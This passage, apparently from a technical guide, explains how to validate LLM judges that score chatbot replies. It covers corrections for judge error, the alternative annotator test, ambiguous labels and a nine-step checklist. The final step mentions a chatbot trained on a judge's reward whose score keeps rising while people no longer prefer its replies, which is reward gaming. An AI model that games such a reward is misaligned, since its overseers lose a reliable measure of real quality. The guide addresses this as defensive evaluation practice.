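The next table shows what each method would give on average for the dismissive replies, assuming 10,000 judged replies and 200 randomly chosen ones with human labels.

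| Method | Estimated rate | 95% margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 17% | ±0.7 |
| 200 human labels alone | 10% | ±4.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 10% | ±6.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10% | ±4.6 |
| PPI++ with $\lambda = 0.45$ | 10% | ±3.5 |

The judge alone gives a precise but wrong answer. Rogan–Gladen is less precise than using the human labels alone, because it uses the 200 labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and discards their direct evidence about the true rate. It makes more sense when the error rates come from an earlier, larger sample and there is good reason to think they still apply. Even PPI++ improves only modestly on the human labels, although a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 sounds fairly accurate.

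### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

These corrections depend on people continuing to label some replies. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test for whether a team can justify using the judge in place of another human annotator. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

The procedure leaves out one annotator at a time. For each item, it checks whether the judge or the excluded annotator is closer to the remaining annotators, and a tie counts in favour of both. Suppose the judge is closer on 20 of 100 replies, the annotator is closer on 25, and they tie on 55. The judge is then at least as good on 75% of the replies and the annotator on 80%.

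Because human labels cost more, the test subtracts an allowance, $\varepsilon$, from the annotator's figure, then uses a t-test to check whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than the result. Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge in this example is compared with 60%, and the p-value is about 0.01. With 0.1, it is compared with 70%, and the p-value is about 0.23. After a correction for multiple tests, the judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

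One of their ten datasets contains expert ratings of the emotional support that language models gave to queer teenagers. Only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed overall. When the team tested ten aspects of support separately, every model did well on sensitivity, but none passed on four other aspects, which often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. A model that passes overall can therefore still fail on particular qualities.

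The results also depended on the prompt. In repeated tests on the same data, with three annotators and 100 replies, adding four examples to the prompt raised the average share of annotators that Gemini 1.5 Flash beat from 2% to 61%. The same change lowered GPT-4o's share from 55% to 3%.

Calderon and colleagues warn that a judge can look good when compared with weak annotators, so researchers should report how well the annotators agreed. A judge that passes their test can still give biased average scores, because it may make the same mistake on every reply, while different annotators' mistakes partly cancel out. A team that has replaced its annotators therefore still needs some human labels to correct the judge's averages.

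The original test needs several people to label the same items. *AltRA-Test* (2026) is a version for datasets without shared annotators. It checks whether agreement across the whole dataset stays about as high when the judge replaces a human annotator.

### When more than one rating is defensible

Some replies can reasonably count as both a weak and a strong interpretation. If a human rater and a judge must each choose one label, they may appear to disagree even when they understand the reply the same way.

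*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects the choice of judge. It compares five LLM judges on Civil Comments, a public dataset of online comments with toxicity ratings. The available data combined "not toxic" with "hard to say", so it was unclear how many of the people who gave that answer would also have accepted "toxic". The team tried several assumptions about that number. The table shows how often two of the judges would make the same decision as people about whether to allow a comment.

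| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 40% | 0.42 | 1.00 |

Choosing the judge by ordinary agreement with the majority label selected Claude every time. At an assumed share of 30%, Claude was 34% worse than Mistral Small. The data can't test the assumption behind this reversal, and Mistral Small's results suggest that it called nearly every comment toxic. The example still shows that forced choices can omit the information needed to pick the right judge.

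Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable, or at least adding an explicit "maybe" option. In their simulations, collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than changing the agreement metric did. With a "maybe" option, one rating per item worked as well as three without it. Better labels also matter for prediction-powered inference, which corrects the judge towards the human raters' answers, even when the format forced them to choose just one.

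### Choosing and checking a judge

For a team that wants to score its own chatbot, these results suggest the following procedure.

1. Decide what the score is for and whose opinion it should predict, such as that of users or experts.

2. Collect human labels on the same kind of text that the judge will score. About 100 replies with three raters each are enough for a first test. Let raters mark every answer they would accept, and hide the judge's verdict from them. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the verdict, which can pull people's answers towards it.

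3. Find enough examples of rare failures. Estimating a sensitivity of 0.8 to within ten points takes about 60 true cases, or roughly 600 random replies if the failure rate is 10%. To estimate the rate itself, label equal numbers of flagged and unflagged replies, then weight each group by its share of all replies. In the earlier example, 100 of each would give a margin of ±3.0 points, better than any method in the table that corrects the judge's error.

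4. Use some of the labels to improve the prompt and compare several judges, including a fine-tuned model if there are a few hundred labels. Keep the rest for a final test. Include a judge that always gives the most common answer and one that scores only length, since a useful judge should clearly beat both.

5. Report results for each quality separately, and measure agreement between people in the same way as agreement with the judge. If the judge is going to replace a rater, run the alternative annotator test with an allowance chosen in advance.

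6. Pad some replies with empty sentences, swap the order in comparisons, and change irrelevant details about the user. The verdicts should stay the same.

7. Choose a judge from a different model family than the chatbot and any simulated user. Correct the averages separately for each chatbot, because inflation varies between them, and publish the margins of error.

8. Record the exact model version and prompt. Rerun the labelled set whenever the judge changes, and label new replies whenever the chatbot or its users change.

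9. If the score is a training reward, keep a second judge out of training and regularly ask people to compare new replies with old ones. Stop training if the reward keeps rising but people no longer prefer the new replies.
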